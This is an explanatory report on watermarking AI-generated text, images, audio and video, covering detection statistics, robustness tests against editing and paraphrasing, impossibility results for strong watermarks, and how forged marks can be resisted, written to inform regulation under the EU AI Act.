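# Watermarks on AI-generated content: governing robustness, forgery resistance and traceability

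## How AI content is marked and what a rule can demand of the mark

AI watermarking hides a machine-readable signal in the text, images, sound or video that an AI system produces, so that a program can later recognise the content as artificial. It is one of several ways to mark such content. A mark is any machine-readable sign, inside the content or attached to it, that AI made or altered the content. For years marking was voluntary, but since August 2026 Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required it of providers (the companies and people who offer generative AI systems). Other jurisdictions have their own rules.

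A rule that only requires AI content to be marked can be met with a mark that is easy to remove, easy to forge, or useless for tracing who made the content. Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces watermarks to thirteenth-century Italy, where the wire in a papermaker's mould left thinner lines in the damp sheet, visible against the light. Papermakers soon used the lines as trademarks. Digital watermarks arrived in the early 1990s, mostly to catch people copying music and film. Some cinema watermarks let a studio identify the theatre, and even the seat, from which somebody filmed the screen.

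### Four ways to do it

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that records where the file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. The software that makes the file computes a hash (a short number derived from the file's exact bits), puts it in the note along with details such as the maker and the date, and signs the note with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. Anthropic's model Claude attaches such a note to the PNG and JPEG files it produces, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A screenshot copies the picture without the note, and re-uploading a file often strips it. Fernandez cites a 2018 study by Imatag that found copyright metadata on only 3% of images online.

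Fingerprinting does not change the content. A program computes a compact description of how an image looks or a recording sounds, stores it in a database, and compares later uploads against it. A fingerprint should barely change when somebody compresses or resizes the picture, whereas the hash in signed metadata changes completely if one bit of the file changes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses fingerprinting to find known images of child sexual abuse. To use the method on AI content, a provider would have to fingerprint everything it generates, and Fernandez (2026) argues in *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance* that this does not scale well.

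With logging, the provider keeps a record of its outputs and searches it when someone submits a suspicious text. A reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog suggested a version that would store no readable text. The provider would cut every output into chunks, keep a hash of each chunk, and let the public check whether a given hash is in the database. Another reader asked what would stop the company from adding the hash of any text it liked. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), lists three more limits. Logs need a lot of storage and coordination between companies, they can expose people's private exchanges with a model, and they cannot cover open-source models, which run on other people's machines. Neither logging nor fingerprinting marks the content itself, since the evidence stays in the provider's database.

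A watermark puts evidence of AI origin into the content as a pattern in word choices or pixels that people do not notice. It needs no database and goes wherever the content goes. Providers can combine methods, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists both a text watermark and C2PA notes for its current models.

Detecting a deliberate mark differs from using the "AI detectors" that teachers use, which look for habits of style that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues report that the error rates of such tools typically do not fall below one in a thousand, and that no theory guarantees even that figure on unfamiliar material. A watermark's designer knows what result the detector should give on unmarked content, and can use that to calculate how often it will report a mark that isn't there.

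### A text watermark, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, but for simplicity we treat every token as a whole word. At each step the model computes a probability p for every candidate word, and the software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. In 2022 Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed keeping the probabilities but changing how the software picks a word from them. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson writes that, as far as he knows, this was the first proposal to watermark a language model. He never published a paper on it, so the formulas and proofs that follow come from Fernandez.

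In a sentence that Anthropic uses, "The weather today was cold and…", a model might give "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.1. The watermarking program combines a secret key with the last few words of the text and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1, say 0.5 for "grey", 0.8 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "windy". The model then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Here that is "overcast", with about 0.48, against 0.31 for "grey" and 0.03 for "windy". A silly word such as "sugary" has practically no chance. If its probability is one in ten thousand, its r is raised to the ten-thousandth power, which shrinks even 0.999 to less than one in twenty thousand.

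The exponent 1/p ensures that, averaged over all possible keys, each word wins with probability exactly p, as it would with the die. The word with the largest r^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p, and this quantity behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes on average p times an hour. When several such buses run independently, the chance that a particular one arrives first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the words' probabilities, which add up to 1, so each word's chance of winning is p.

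A rival family of schemes, which began with a 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, does change the probabilities of words. The key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step, the software makes green words more likely, and the detector counts them. In a public dispute about quality, the technology blogger John Gruber attacked Claude's watermark because he could not see how a signal in the choice of words could leave the meaning of the prose unchanged. Aaronson replied that there was no original document to damage, only probabilities from which the software would have drawn one text or another. That is right for schemes like his, but Gruber has more of a point about green lists, since a strong enough preference for green words degrades the text.

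Detection requires the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. The detector recomputes r for each word in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). An r of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, 0.8 adds 1.61, and 0.99 adds 4.6. If the text isn't watermarked, the r values are random and unrelated to the words. Each term then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score over T words has a mean of T and a standard deviation of √T. Words in watermarked text tend to have a higher r because the watermark favours such words during generation.

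How much higher the score goes depends on how free the choice was. A word that the model was certain of (p = 1) contributes 1 on average, exactly what it would contribute in unmarked text. One chosen with p = 1/2 contributes 1.5 on average, and one chosen with p = 1/10 contributes about 2.9. Fernandez proves a lower bound for the text as a whole: the expected score is at least

T + 0.645H

where 0.645 is π²/6 − 1, and H is the text's entropy term, the sum of −p ln p over the words that the model chose.

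If H is 0.3 per word (the maximum is about 0.37), as in prose where the model usually had a real choice, the expected gain over 200 words is 0.645 × 60, or about 39 points. The standard deviation is about 14, so the gain is 2.7 standard deviations, which is suggestive but hardly proof. Over 1,000 words, the expected gain is about 194 points and the standard deviation is 32. That gain is 6.1 standard deviations, which would almost never occur by chance. Longer texts give stronger evidence because the expected gain grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length.

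These figures are lower bounds, and real text can exceed them. For an even choice between two words, the true gain is 0.5, more than twice the bound. But the way the figures scale explains why short and factual texts are hard to mark. If H drops from 0.3 to 0.05 per word, the same bound requires about 7,200 words to reach the 2.7 standard deviations that 200 words reached before. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so a watermark has no choice of words to influence. Proofread text is also hard to mark, because nearly all its words are the human author's.

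Anthropic expects program code to carry less of a watermark than other text, because so much of it has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of room for a watermark in variable names, spacing and the many equivalent ways to solve a small problem. Both can be true, since a long program offers many choices even if each line offers few.

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted, replaces the single contest with a knockout tournament. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes how the software draws many candidate words from the model's own probabilities, pairs them off, and in each round advances the one with the higher key-dependent value. The same prompt and key can therefore yield different texts, which Aaronson's scheme does not allow. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets out the common version, in which those values are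 0s and 1s, a coin toss breaks ties, and the detector counts the 1s that belong to the words in the text.

### False alarms, missed marks and the bit test for images

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the detector reports content as marked. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that the detector reports as marked, and the true positive rate is the share of marked content that it reports as marked. Raising the threshold lowers both. In the example above, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold about 2.4 standard deviations above the average score for unmarked text. If the watermark did no better than the bound, a marked 200-word passage would exceed that threshold about six times in ten, and a marked 1,000-word passage almost every time.

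Whether a 1% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how many items are checked. If the detector performed as advertised, a teacher checking 300 honest essays would wrongly flag about three students. Fernandez, who did his research at Meta, points out that people upload billions of images to Facebook every day, so even a rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of daily false detections.

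Images leave more room for a signal. Engineers usually train two neural networks together, an embedder that encodes a string of bits in faint changes to the pixels and an extractor that reads the bits back. During training, they crop, compress or otherwise damage the image before extraction, so that the networks learn an encoding that survives. The string is the watermark's payload, the message it carries beyond its presence. To test an image, the detector compares the extracted bits with the provider's string and counts the matches.

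Each bit of a watermark should match by chance half the time on an unmarked image. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) applies this to PixelSeal, an open 256-bit watermark from Meta. Unmarked images would match 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and 148 is the smallest number of matches they would reach less than 1% of the time. An image therefore passes as watermarked if at least 148 bits, or 57.8%, match. In a small trial, five freshly watermarked images all scored 99.6% or better. A perfect match is 16 standard deviations above the chance average, so a marked image can lose many of its bits and still pass.

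All of these error rates rest on assumptions about unmarked content, and Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that the assumptions often fail. They tested seven text watermarks and three image watermarks with 1,000 different keys. Many schemes promise a false positive rate that holds only on average over all the keys a provider might draw, but a provider draws one key and uses it for everything. If nine keys in ten never raised a false alarm and the tenth flagged 10% of human writing, the average would be 1%, but a provider that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten. In the worst cases, the real rate could pass 40% where the advertised rate was 1%. Their examples are SynthID-Text on Python code and the image watermark Stable Signature on screenshots of web pages.

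Dao and colleagues tested the detector they believe Google uses for SynthID-Text. It sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, so it works only when new text resembles that sample. On Python code, it failed with every key they tried.

For schemes such as Aaronson's, Dao and colleagues propose demanding much more evidence. To keep the false positive rate under 1% for nearly every key, a provider can split the 1% into two allowances, one for drawing a bad key and one for false alarms with a good key, and multiply them to get the threshold. Two allowances of 0.5% give 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. In the worked example, a text must then score about four standard deviations above the unmarked average. The 1,000-word text still reaches that score, but the 200-word text on average does not. The remedy doesn't help detectors that take their threshold from a sample, so Dao and colleagues advise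 against using those where a false accusation would do serious harm.

### Three properties and three levels

Robustness is how well a mark stays detectable after the content changes, whether by accident or on purpose. Fernandez follows an older convention that limits the term to surviving ordinary processing, such as compression, and treats resistance to deliberate removal as "security". *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts both as robustness. The wider meaning is more useful for reading laws, which tend to require a "robust" mark without specifying what it must withstand.

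Forgery resistance means that nobody without the provider's key can make content carry the provider's mark. Forgery is deliberate, so the false positive rate, which measures accidental detections, does not capture it. A forger might copy the watermark from a harmless AI image onto a genuine photograph to discredit the photograph, or onto vile content to embarrass the provider. Cao and colleagues warn that without forgery resistance even a robust watermark becomes unreliable. Robustness also conflicts with forgery resistance, because a mark that survives heavy editing will survive an edit that reverses the content's meaning.

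Traceability is how specifically a mark identifies the source of content, which may be AI in general, a provider, one of its models, a user's account or a single generation. It depends largely on the payload. If a provider puts the same 256 bits into every image, a match identifies only the provider, but if it gives each customer a different string and keeps a table of who has which, a match identifies the customer. Anthropic says Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

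The four marking methods differ widely in robustness, forgery resistance and traceability. Signed metadata is very hard to forge, but taking a screenshot removes it. An image watermark survives a screenshot, but anyone who has the embedder and the provider's string can add the watermark to a real photo. A log can link content directly to an account, but people have to trust the company that keeps it.

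Rules can therefore be sorted by how much they require:

- **Level 1.** The mark must be detectable after ordinary handling. Forgery resistance and tracing to a user are optional.
- **Level 2.** The mark must also resist forgery, so that it can serve as evidence that a provider's system made the content.
- **Level 3.** The mark must also lead back to an account or a single generation.

Level 1 is enough for a platform that wants to label posts "AI-generated", where a forged mark results in a wrong label. Level 2 matters when the origin of content is disputed, for example when a company denies that its system produced a defamatory image. Even then the evidence is limited, as Anthropic acknowledges that detection of its own watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Level 3 builds on level 2 because if outsiders can forge a mark that names an account, they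 can frame the account's owner.

The ordering is for explanation, and real laws need not follow it. A legislature could require an account number in every file without addressing forgery, or require forgery-proof signatures that are lost when someone re-uploads the picture.

Nemecek and colleagues propose a certification scheme that is the closest thing in the literature to these three levels. Their baseline certificate tests whether a watermark survives routine changes such as compression and paraphrasing, which roughly corresponds to level 1. Another certificate, for "adversarial resilience", also tests against deliberate removal and against forgery by an attacker who can query the detector a limited number of times. That covers much of level 2, but it doesn't guarantee protection against every forger because the scheme excludes attackers with unlimited resources. A certificate for detection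 across companies matches none of the three levels. They deliberately leave level 3 out of the baseline. They read Article 50 as being about which model made the content, not who used it, and they would require a separate legal basis and a privacy review before any provider gave each user a key.

*What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, a 2024 position paper by Fernandez, Level and Furon, argues that robustness "is not truly problematic" and favours work on how to use and trust a detector's results, and on getting different companies' systems to work together. That judgement is easier to accept for images than for text. An unaltered 256-bit image watermark can score 16 standard deviations above chance, while the guaranteed margin for the 200-word passage in the worked example is less than three standard deviations, even before any editing.

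## Surviving editing and deliberate removal

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that measured results contradict two of the main public objections to text watermarks. When Article 50 took effect in August 2026, many users complained that these watermarks were easy to remove and therefore useless, while others complained that they could never be removed. The measured results vary greatly, though, with the medium and with how people alter the content.

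Ordinary handling means changes made without thinking about the watermark, such as compressing a photo, cropping it or translating a text. Deliberate removal is editing meant to defeat the detector. Both can involve the same operation. A student who has a second model reword an essay may want better prose or may want to hide having used the first model, and the detector receives the same words either way. But someone trying to remove the mark can choose the most damaging edit and keep going until the mark is gone.

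### Why each medium loses its mark differently

In text, changing one word damages the evidence from several. The detector described earlier recomputes a random number for each word from the secret key and the last few words. Suppose it uses the last four. Each term in the score then depends on five words, and if an editor has replaced any of them, the term is worth no more than one from unmarked text. If the editor replaces a share q of the words at random, the share of the signal that survives is about

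(1 − q)^5

Replacing one word in ten leaves 59% of the signal, and replacing one in five leaves 33%. For the 1,000-word text in the earlier example, the guaranteed average gain falls from 6.1 standard deviations to 3.6 after an editor replaces a tenth of the words, and to 2.0 after a fifth, which is below the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Scattered changes weaken the signal more than the same number of changes in one paragraph. A designer can make the watermark survive editing better by basing it on only one preceding word. Replacing a fifth of the words then leaves 64% of the signal, but outsiders can learn and forge the pattern more easily.

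Translation replaces every word, so it destroys a pattern of this kind. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes schemes that derive the green list from the meaning of the preceding words instead of the words themselves. One was designed specifically to survive translation. Puccetti also cites a 2023 scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that takes its random numbers from a secret sequence. It could detect passages as short as 35 tokens after random edits had replaced up to half the tokens, though the result depended heavily on how much choice the model had when writing.

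Watermarks survive editing more easily in images because every pixel can change while the picture stays recognisable. The embedder can spread each bit of the payload over the whole picture, and the extractor is trained on damaged copies. Compression discards fine detail that viewers don't notice, so the embedder has to be trained to put the pattern in the information that compression keeps. Cropping removes some of the areas that carry the bits and shifts the rest. According to Fritz (2026) in the Commission's companion study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, heavy cropping can remove so much of the pattern that detection fails.

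Meta's open watermark VideoSeal computes a mark once every few frames and copies it to the frames in between, so a clip can lose frames without losing the mark. Sound has no duplicate copies of the same instant. Playing a recording faster compresses the whole signal, so no part of it keeps the pattern at its original pace, which probably explains the worst audio result below.

### The test by Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday

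The PixelSeal trial mentioned earlier was part of a test that Nemecek and colleagues ran on four media. They took five outputs in each medium and made two everyday edits to every output.

The researchers tested four watermarks, each against two separate edits. Google's open model Gemma generated texts carrying SynthID-Text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o made two versions of each, a paraphrase and a cut to two or three sentences. The researchers played ten-second sound clips carrying Meta's AudioSeal 25% faster or added white noise. They compressed images carrying PixelSeal as JPEGs at quality 50 or added noise. They removed ten of the 49 frames from short videos carrying VideoSeal or added noise. The thresholds for text (0.52) and audio (0.5) came from published documentation. For images and video, the researchers used the 57.8% match explained earlier.

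In text and audio, the detectors recognised 9 of the 10 originals but only 1 of the 20 edited versions. In images and video, they recognised all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 edited versions.

The text scores were poor even before editing. SynthID-Text's score here is the share of 1s among the words' key-dependent values, which should be about 0.5 in unmarked text. The five original texts scored between 0.505 and 0.527. One of them failed detection, and another scored exactly at the threshold. The images started much further above their detection threshold. Compression left at least 96.5% of the bits correct, while noise left between 61% and 74% correct. Even the worst of the noisy images had nine more correct bits than detection required.

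Five outputs are enough to reveal a collapse in detection but too few to measure the detection rate. A system that detects only 55% of edited outputs would score five out of five about one time in twenty, and a system that detects 45% would score zero just as often. The 20 edited versions in each half of the test aren't 20 independent trials either, because each original appears twice.

Nemecek and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 marked outputs per system. They set each threshold so that about 1% of unedited, unmarked outputs would exceed it, and used open rewriting models for the text edits. They also reduced the power of the image and video noise to a tenth of what it was in the small test.

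| System and edit | Marked outputs detected before the edit | Marked outputs detected after it | Unmarked outputs wrongly flagged after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, paraphrase | 86.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| SynthID-Text, summary | 86.6% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| AudioSeal, faster playback | 100% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| AudioSeal, noise | 100% | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| PixelSeal, compression | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
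| PixelSeal, noise | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| VideoSeal, dropped frames | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| VideoSeal, noise | 100% | 97.8% | 1.4% |

Most of the small test's pattern holds up in the larger run, and paraphrasing does remove the text watermark. The main exception is noisy audio, where detection rose from one clip in five to 93.4%. Nemecek and colleagues attribute the increase to lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.127. That can't be the whole explanation, because only two of the original five clips would have passed at 0.127, and a system with a 93.4% detection rate would detect two or fewer out of five only about one time in 400. The larger run used different prompts, so the choice of sounds probably mattered too.

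The detector did no better on summaries than on paraphrases, although the summary row looks better. It flagged 32.9% of marked summaries but also 27.5% of unmarked ones, so a positive result on a summary is almost no evidence of where the text came from. A likely reason is that the summaries are short. The researchers set the threshold on whole passages, and the scores of very short texts vary much more by chance.

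The video and audio "speed" edits were also different. The video edit removed some frames and left the others intact, while the audio edit changed the entire recording. The difference between 100% and 2.8% may therefore be due as much to the edits as to the watermarks. All four systems stood in for products whose detectors do not reveal their scores. The audio clips were sound effects such as thunder and a coffee machine, whereas AudioSeal's developers had cloned voices in mind.

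In another experiment, Nemecek and colleagues had a different AI model paraphrase 250 passages carrying a SynthID-Text watermark, while keeping the order, information and length. The detector recognised the watermark in 82% of the passages before paraphrasing and in 6.8% afterwards. When the second model added its own watermark, from the green-list family, the detector for that watermark recognised 43.2% of the paraphrased passages. In those cases, a reader could still learn that some AI had produced the text.

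### What the Commission studies and the benchmarks add

Fritz judges image and video watermarks "moderately robust". They survive simple edits, and anyone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph has to take extra steps that will probably degrade it. Combined edits are harder to survive, and heavy compression together with geometric changes still breaks many video systems. Cao and colleagues are somewhat harsher about image watermarks, finding that many earlier methods withstand only basic distortions. Fritz also complains that most of the evidence is academic, with little experience of what attackers do to watermarks in use.

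Puccetti grades the methods for text on a five-point scale, by how many words of a passage of about 200 somebody has to change before detection suffers. Watermarks get the middle grade, for a moderate number of words. Signed metadata gets the lowest, since any change invalidates it. Logging does slightly better than watermarking because the provider searches its records for similar passages and does not need a pattern to survive. The grades are Puccetti's judgement, and they fit light human editing better than rewriting by a machine, because a paraphrase can change most of the words at once. Puccetti lists paraphrasing among the main obstacles to adopting marks for text. However, in a follow-up study that Puccetti cites, the inventors of green-list watermarks found that paraphrases often left stretches of the original long enough to carry the signal.

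Such disagreements are hard to settle without a common test. Nemecek and colleagues recommend starting from existing benchmarks, which apply standard edits to marked content and measure what the detector still recognises. MarkMyWords covers text, WAVES images and AudioMarkBench audio. Video has no community benchmark yet, so they suggest borrowing the protocol VideoSeal's developers used. Nemecek and colleagues regard all of these as research tools that no regulator has adopted, which is compatible with Fritz's complaint that the field lacks unified benchmarks.

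A fair benchmark also has to control for the strength of the mark. A provider can make a green-list watermark more durable by favouring green words more heavily, but this makes the prose somewhat worse. If a benchmark ignored strength, the method with the worst prose could rank first. WaterBench, another text benchmark that Puccetti describes, therefore adjusts every method to the same strength before comparing them.

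### Why no watermark can survive everything

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarking is impossible. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly damaging the quality of the content. The theorem does not cover weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes.

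It assumes that the attacker can judge whether one output answers a prompt as well as another. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and that, over many steps, can turn any good answer into practically any other. Mathematicians call this last condition mixing, which means that after enough steps the current answer no longer depends on the starting one.

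Given these abilities, the proof is short. A detector with few false alarms can accept only a small share of all the good answers that could exist, because otherwise it would flag a lot of unmarked work. An attacker who makes many small changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, eventually arrives at what is in effect a random good answer, which almost certainly carries no mark. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. Nor does the attacker need a model as good as the one that wrote the text. (Anyone who had such a model, without a watermark, could simply ask it for a fresh answer.)

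The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. To replace an essay, for example, Zhang and colleagues say that any other essay that would earn the same grade will do. When they tried a version of the attack on three text watermarks, the average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual cut-off for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the originals, but it compared only the texts from which the attack had removed the watermark.

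*CLUE-MARK* (2024) contains a related proof that no image watermarking scheme can simultaneously avoid false alarms, reliably detect its own marks, be invisible to anyone without the key, and survive every change that preserves quality. The clearest conflict is between the first and last requirements. Replacing a marked picture with an equally good unmarked one counts as a change that preserves quality, so a perfectly robust detector would have to report a mark in the new picture, which would be a false alarm.

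*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested how far real attackers satisfy the assumptions, using three other text watermarks or variants. Attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps, and language models then judged which of two starting texts each result had come from. In 4,555 tests, the models between them always found the right one, so the results were still traceable to their origin, which mixing should prevent. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of only 77% against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, and about 10% of the time once people had excluded the texts whose quality had suffered.

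Puccetti thinks these results call the theorem into question. They cast doubt on its assumptions, but they don't invalidate the proof or show that watermarks are safe. The quarter of attacks that succeeded removed the watermark while leaving recognisable traces of the text's origin, so mixing guarantees removal but isn't necessary for it. The judges in the study were models from 2024 and early 2025. Zhang and colleagues predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved greatly since then. The 10% figure is best read as a measurement of one kind of attack at one time.

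The paraphrasing results are consistent with this. A single rewriting pass defeated SynthID-Text in more than 90% of cases, without a long search. Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, but on different watermarks and mostly on longer texts of around 500 words, which contain more evidence of a watermark.

A law that requires a permanent mark without qualification therefore asks for something no provider can guarantee. The theorem doesn't show that every mark is easy to remove or that ordinary editing will destroy it. It doesn't apply to weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes. It also shows only that an attacker can get some unmarked output of equal quality. That is enough for a student who needs an essay, but someone who wants to pass off a particular picture as a photograph needs that picture or something very close to it.

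### Keeping honest people honest

A watermark that capable adversaries can defeat may still be worth having, because most people who share an AI picture have no reason to attack the mark. If it survives the upload, the platform can label the picture without anyone's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues are pessimistic about strong watermarks but see similar uses for weak ones. Developers could keep AI output out of their training data, and cheating or spreading misinformation would at least become less convenient.

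The obvious objection is that the people most likely to remove a watermark are the deceivers lawmakers worry about. Fritz adds that enforcement is difficult because a picture that has lost its watermark looks normal, so an inspector who doesn't know it had one can't see that anything is missing. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person made something. Fritz recommends attaching signed metadata as well, so that a remover has to defeat both, and keeping other detection methods in reserve.

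For images and video, the argument from honest users seems sound, since the marks in the larger test survived nearly all of the ordinary edits. Text watermarks don't reliably survive ordinary editing. Asking a second model to polish a paragraph usually removes the watermark, though the user may not be trying to hide anything. Audio falls in between. AudioSeal survived noise but not a 25% change of speed, which people often make when they share clips.

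### When robustness becomes a duty

Under a best-effort rule, a provider can use a reasonable method and explain its limits. The AI Act partly takes this approach, because it requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. A strict duty requires a result that a provider can fail to achieve, so someone must specify what the watermark has to survive. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) defines a watermark as robust only with respect to a stated family of changes.

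A list of edits that a watermark must survive should also specify how strong each edit is. Fritz suggests JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50, blurring, resizing, and a crop that keeps the central 80% of the picture. For audio, the draft scorecard by Nemecek and colleagues gives full marks to a watermark that survives a 5% change of tempo, but their own test sped the clips up by 25%. A system could conceivably earn the top score for tempo and still fail on almost every clip in the test. The list should also include sequences of edits, since someone may crop a picture, take a screenshot of it and then upload it.

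Combining methods helps only if either one is enough by itself. For example, content with both a watermark and signed metadata stays recognisable as long as one of them survives. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) analyses a design that puts a digital signature inside a watermark, so the parts depend on each other. The design is guaranteed to survive only edits that both the watermark and the signed description of the content survive, and their chances of failure are added together.

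The rule then needs a passing threshold. For sensitive uses, Nemecek and colleagues propose detecting at least 90% of marked content after editing, with no more than 1% false alarms. PixelSeal and VideoSeal would pass on the edits in the table. SynthID-Text would fail even before editing, at 86.6%, because the passages were at most 200 tokens long. False alarms also need to be measured after editing. Otherwise, a detector that flags a quarter of all summaries could be credited with recognising some of them.

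A legislature that wanted a strict duty for text would have to exempt short passages and paraphrases, accept a much lower pass mark, or push providers towards logging. Logging tolerates more editing, but it requires companies to store what people ask their models to write, and Puccetti doubts that this is compatible with the right to erasure in EU data protection law. Puccetti also argues that any test should allow for a point at which a person has changed the output so much that the AI merely assisted, after which losing the watermark would be the correct outcome.

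Finally, the rule has to specify which attackers, if any, the mark must withstand. The certificates described earlier cover ordinary editing and attackers with limited resources. Nemecek and colleagues exclude attackers with unlimited resources because of the impossibility theorem. A duty that covers only ordinary editing can rely on a fairly stable list of tests. If it also covers attackers, the tests have to keep changing. Fritz expects an arms race in which a watermark that passes one year may fail the next.

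## Resistance to forged marks

A forged mark can make a provider seem responsible for content that its system never made, or discredit a genuine photograph. A politician caught on camera, for example, can point to the mark and say that AI made the picture. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, connect this harm with the "liar's dividend", the advantage that liars gain once people know that any recording might be fake.

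Most of the remedies for forged marks protect the provider better than a photographer whose work has been discredited. A provider falsely blamed for a picture at least holds the key and can examine the mark, but the photographer may have no dealings with the provider at all.

### What counts as a forgery

The false positive rate misses forgery because of the way it is defined. Zhao and colleagues say that a detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for any fixed piece of content x,

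Pr[Detect(x) = true] ≤ ε

where the probability comes from drawing the detection key at random. The content exists first and the key comes afterwards, so the content cannot depend on the key. A novelist who has never seen the provider's output is in that position. A forger is not, because a forger can collect marked outputs and shape new content to fit them.

The guarantee also leaves out some honest people. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) describe a user who reads a model's answer and rewrites it thoroughly. The new text may still be correlated with the key, and the false positive rate doesn't measure how often the detector will flag it. They add that as marked text spreads, the same could happen to people who wrote every word themselves.

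Zhao and colleagues define unforgeability as a game against an attacker. The attacker may send the watermarked model any prompts and collects the responses in a set, Q. The attacker also receives the attribution key, which is what a verifier needs to test whether the model produced a given item. The attacker then submits some content x. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time,

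Pr[Attribute(x) = true and x ∉ Q] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which determines the length of the keys, and negl(λ) eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and so on as λ grows. Designers choose λ large enough that the event never happens in practice. The attacker wins by producing anything that passes the attribution test, except an exact copy of a model output, which the model did make.

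### One changed word

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word leaflet about a medicine that says "Never give this medicine to a baby." Someone replaces "Never" with "Always" and publishes the leaflet as the work of the model's provider.

If the watermark depends on the last four words, as in the earlier example, the change affects only five of the 1,000 terms in the detector's score. The guaranteed gain drops from about 194 points to 193. That is still 6.1 standard deviations, so the detector reports the altered leaflet as marked.

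This is the right result for robustness, because a detector that failed after one changed word in a thousand would be useless. But under the strict definition, the altered leaflet is a forgery because it is not in Q. No single yes-or-no test can meet both requirements on the same text. Making the watermark more robust doesn't help, since the more editing it survives, the more a forger can change. Puccetti lists this kind of edit among the three main obstacles to marking text and warns that it could expose providers to legal consequences.

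### Ways round the conflict

Zhao and colleagues propose two tests for the same watermark. The provider embeds the mark once, and whoever checks the content chooses between a robust detector, which looks for traces of the mark, and a strict attribution test, which passes only an exact output of the model. The robust detector finds the mark in the altered leaflet, but the leaflet fails the attribution test. The provider can then say that its model was probably involved but did not write the leaflet as published.

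The strict test has no robustness. If a model wrote a libel and the user then moved one comma, the test also fails, so a failed test does not clear the provider. The design does little for the photographer either. A platform that labels pictures will use the robust detector, because it has to recognise compressed copies, and that detector will flag a real photograph carrying a forged mark. Running the strict test as well would not show whether the mark was forged, since a genuine AI picture also fails it after compression.

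Another approach is to weaken the definition of forgery so that it covers only content unlike anything the model produced. In Lin and colleagues' version for text, the detector should accept a text if and only if it is close to some response that the attacker received from the model. The designer has to define "close" in advance, for instance as a maximum share of substituted symbols. This stops a forger from putting the provider's mark on a threatening letter that the model never wrote. It doesn't stop the leaflet forgery, because the leaflet differs from the original by only one word and so counts as close.

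Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness could capture every decision about blame. They add a second function, called recovery, in which a detector that finds a mark also reconstructs the passage the model originally wrote. If the published version reads "Always give this medicine to a baby" and the recovered passage reads "Never give this medicine to a baby", a reader can tell that someone changed the model's wording.

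In this construction, the model writes text in fixed-length blocks and hides in each one a digest of the previous block and an ordinary digital signature on that digest. The digest lets the verifier work out whether the previous block is still close to the original and, if so, which symbols differ. A lightly edited block therefore passes, whereas the hash in signed metadata only reveals whether anything has changed. To get a foreign block accepted, a forger would have to fake the signature on a new digest or find a foreign text that an existing digest wrongly shows as close to the original. Both are provably infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

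The guarantees cover only substitutions. If somebody inserts a word, every later block boundary shifts and detection is no longer guaranteed. The last block is not protected against forgery because no later block carries its signature. The model also needs enough freedom in word choice to hide a signature, which rules out short and factual texts.

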